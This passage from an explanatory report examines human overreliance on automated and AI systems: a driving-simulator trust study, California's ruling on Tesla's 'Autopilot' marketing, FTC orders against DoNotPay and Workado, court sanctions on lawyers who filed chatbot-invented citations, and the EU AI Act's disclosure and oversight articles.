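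Experience with a system's limits also seems to affect people's trust and reactions over several days. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, had 45 people make five simulated commutes. For one group, the system sometimes announced that it was unavailable and handed back control four seconds later. On the fifth drive, the system failed to respond to a speed-limit sign and gave no warning. The group that had experienced the handovers trusted the system less (3.21 against 3.54 on average) and reacted faster to the failure.

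That result suggests a specific warning, followed immediately by the event it describes, may teach people more than a cautious name. But the two groups came from separate studies, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to them. The handovers also gave drivers practice at taking control, which may have helped more than the messages did.

The evidence indicates that names affect what people think is safe, and that a fuller description including a name can change how people drive. None of these studies shows that a name alone caused a crash or that changing a name prevented one.

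### California's case against Tesla

In November 2023 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading advertising, citing the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" and a statement that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV announced the outcome in December 2025 in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). An administrative law judge had found the marketing misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV accepted the findings but suspended neither licence immediately. It gave Tesla 60 days to change its use of "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days.

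Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". According to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), Tesla had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing by 17 February 2026 and avoided the suspension.

Tesla then sued to overturn the ruling. According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla argued that the DMV had no evidence that Californian consumers were actually confused, and that nobody could buy or use the systems without seeing repeated warnings. The objection about evidence has some force, because a name can sound misleading without having misled a particular buyer. The argument about warnings is weaker, because drivers in the AutonoDrive experiment also received accurate warnings and many still overestimated the system.

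Buyers who want their money back face a similar problem of proof. In October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that they could not sue Tesla as a class over claims that its cars could fully drive themselves. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* attributes the ruling to a lack of proof that all of them had seen the same allegedly false statement on Tesla's website. The court did not decide whether the statement was true.

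Tesla changed what it sold as well as the name. According to heise, it replaced a choice of packages, including the standard version of Autopilot, with a single monthly subscription to Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Any difference in crashes before and after the change of name could therefore come from the name, the software or the kind of driver who pays for a subscription.

### A "robot lawyer" and an AI detector

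The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has acted against companies that could not support their claims about AI. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not employed lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

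DoNotPay compared its service with a human lawyer without the evidence to support the comparison. According to the FTC, it also made false or misleading claims, including one that the service could find legal violations on a small business's website using only the customer's email address. A tester could disprove that claim quickly, but testing the comparison with a lawyer would require giving both the same legal problems and having experts judge the results.

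The FTC made its order against DoNotPay final in February 2025. The order required the company to pay $193,000, tell people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement, and stop claiming without evidence that its service could replace a professional. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

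Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general text, which is only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing. The FTC also alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing.

The final order, in August 2025, imposed no fine but required Workado to have reliable evidence for any future accuracy claim, keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC on its compliance. An accuracy figure that is correct for academic essays is still exaggerated if a company applies it to any text users might paste into the tool.

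Neither case required the FTC to measure reliance, for example by showing how many DoNotPay customers filed a bad legal document or how often teachers wrongly accused students because of Workado's tool. The orders are therefore evidence that companies have sold AI products on claims they could not support, but the payments and notices are weak evidence of how much harm those claims caused.

### Lawyers who had been warned

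Overreliance on chatbots has led lawyers to sign court filings that contain invented citations. In 2023, the court in *Mata v. Avianca* fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Judges, bar associations and law firms then repeatedly warned lawyers that chatbots make up cases, but lawyers continued to cite invented cases in their filings.

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided by a federal court in Alabama in July 2025, a lawyer at a large firm had added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking them. The firm had warned its lawyers about this risk and had a policy on AI use. The judge publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, but she did not punish the firm. She reasoned that fines and embarrassment had not deterred others, since there were already so many similar cases.

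These errors reach courts in different ways. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in September 2025, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The lawyer had written a draft, asked ChatGPT to improve it and used other AI systems to check the result for errors, but had not read the final text before filing it. The court fined him $10,000. In an English case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, the client did the research with AI tools and his solicitor relied on it. Eighteen of the 45 citations referred to cases that did not exist.

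Anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation in a minute or two, and the penalty for a false one can damage a career. Checking was clearly worth the trouble, so sensible delegation can't explain why the lawyers didn't do it. Deadlines, trust in a colleague and the realistic appearance of the citations may all have contributed, but courts write judgments to decide on a penalty and rarely establish which of these mattered most.

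In June 2025, the High Court in London considered *Al-Haroun* together with a similar case and concluded that guidance on its own was insufficient and that leaders of the profession had to take practical measures. That is a reasonable reading of cases in which guidance failed. The cases prove that warnings don't prevent every error, but they can't show how many errors warnings prevent, because courts never see the lawyers who heeded a warning and corrected their filings.

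A public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 decisions involving AI-fabricated material by late 2025. Many concerned people representing themselves, so the total isn't a count of professional failures. It also leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. The total could rise because lawyers are becoming more careless, because more of them use AI, or because judges and opponents are checking more citations.

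A product could make this error harder to commit, for instance by looking up every citation in a legal database and blocking the export of any document that contains one it cannot find. That would catch invented cases but not real cases that the chatbot had misdescribed. The courts held the lawyers who signed the documents responsible and did not compare product designs.

### What European law asks of designers

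The European Union's AI Act places some of the responsibility on the companies that build a system. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and to AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 13 requires providers to give the organisations that deploy a high-risk system clear instructions. These must cover its intended purpose, the accuracy it reached in testing, and known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. An AI detector tested only on academic essays illustrates why such details matter. (A text detector is not necessarily high-risk under the Act.)

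Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, decide not to follow it and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for decisions that people make.

Article 14's requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias is modest. The law firm in *Johnson v. Dunn* had warned its lawyers, and the doctors in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice despite their AI training. A provider could respond to Article 14 with a training slide about automation bias or with an interface that makes errors easier to catch. Article 14 sets no standard for how many wrong recommendations an overseer should be able to reject.

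Rules for cars can be more specific. A United Nations regulation requires driver-assistance systems to detect when the driver looks away. Nkusi and colleagues followed this regulation in a simulator that issued a warning after five seconds. Some of their drivers still reacted dangerously late when the system failed, and a few crashed. An inspector can test whether such a warning appears, and a measurable requirement like this makes it possible to find out that a safeguard is inadequate. That is harder when the law asks only that people remain aware of a bias.

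Disclosure under Article 13 may similarly fail to improve people's decisions. A recruiter can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which recommendations to doubt, and people in the moving-dots experiment used advice poorly even when they had such figures. Published accuracy figures still help buyers compare products and give regulators a claim to test.

The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act and entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Researchers therefore can't yet compare how people rely on systems before and after the duties apply, but they could use the delay to measure how often overseers catch errors now, as a baseline.

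Even then, the woman on warfarin may gain little from these articles. A general-purpose chatbot does not become high-risk just because someone asks it about ibuprofen, though a product sold to give medical advice could qualify as a medical device. Article 13's instructions go to organisations that deploy a system, such as a hospital, so she would see them only if the hospital or the maker chose to pass them on.
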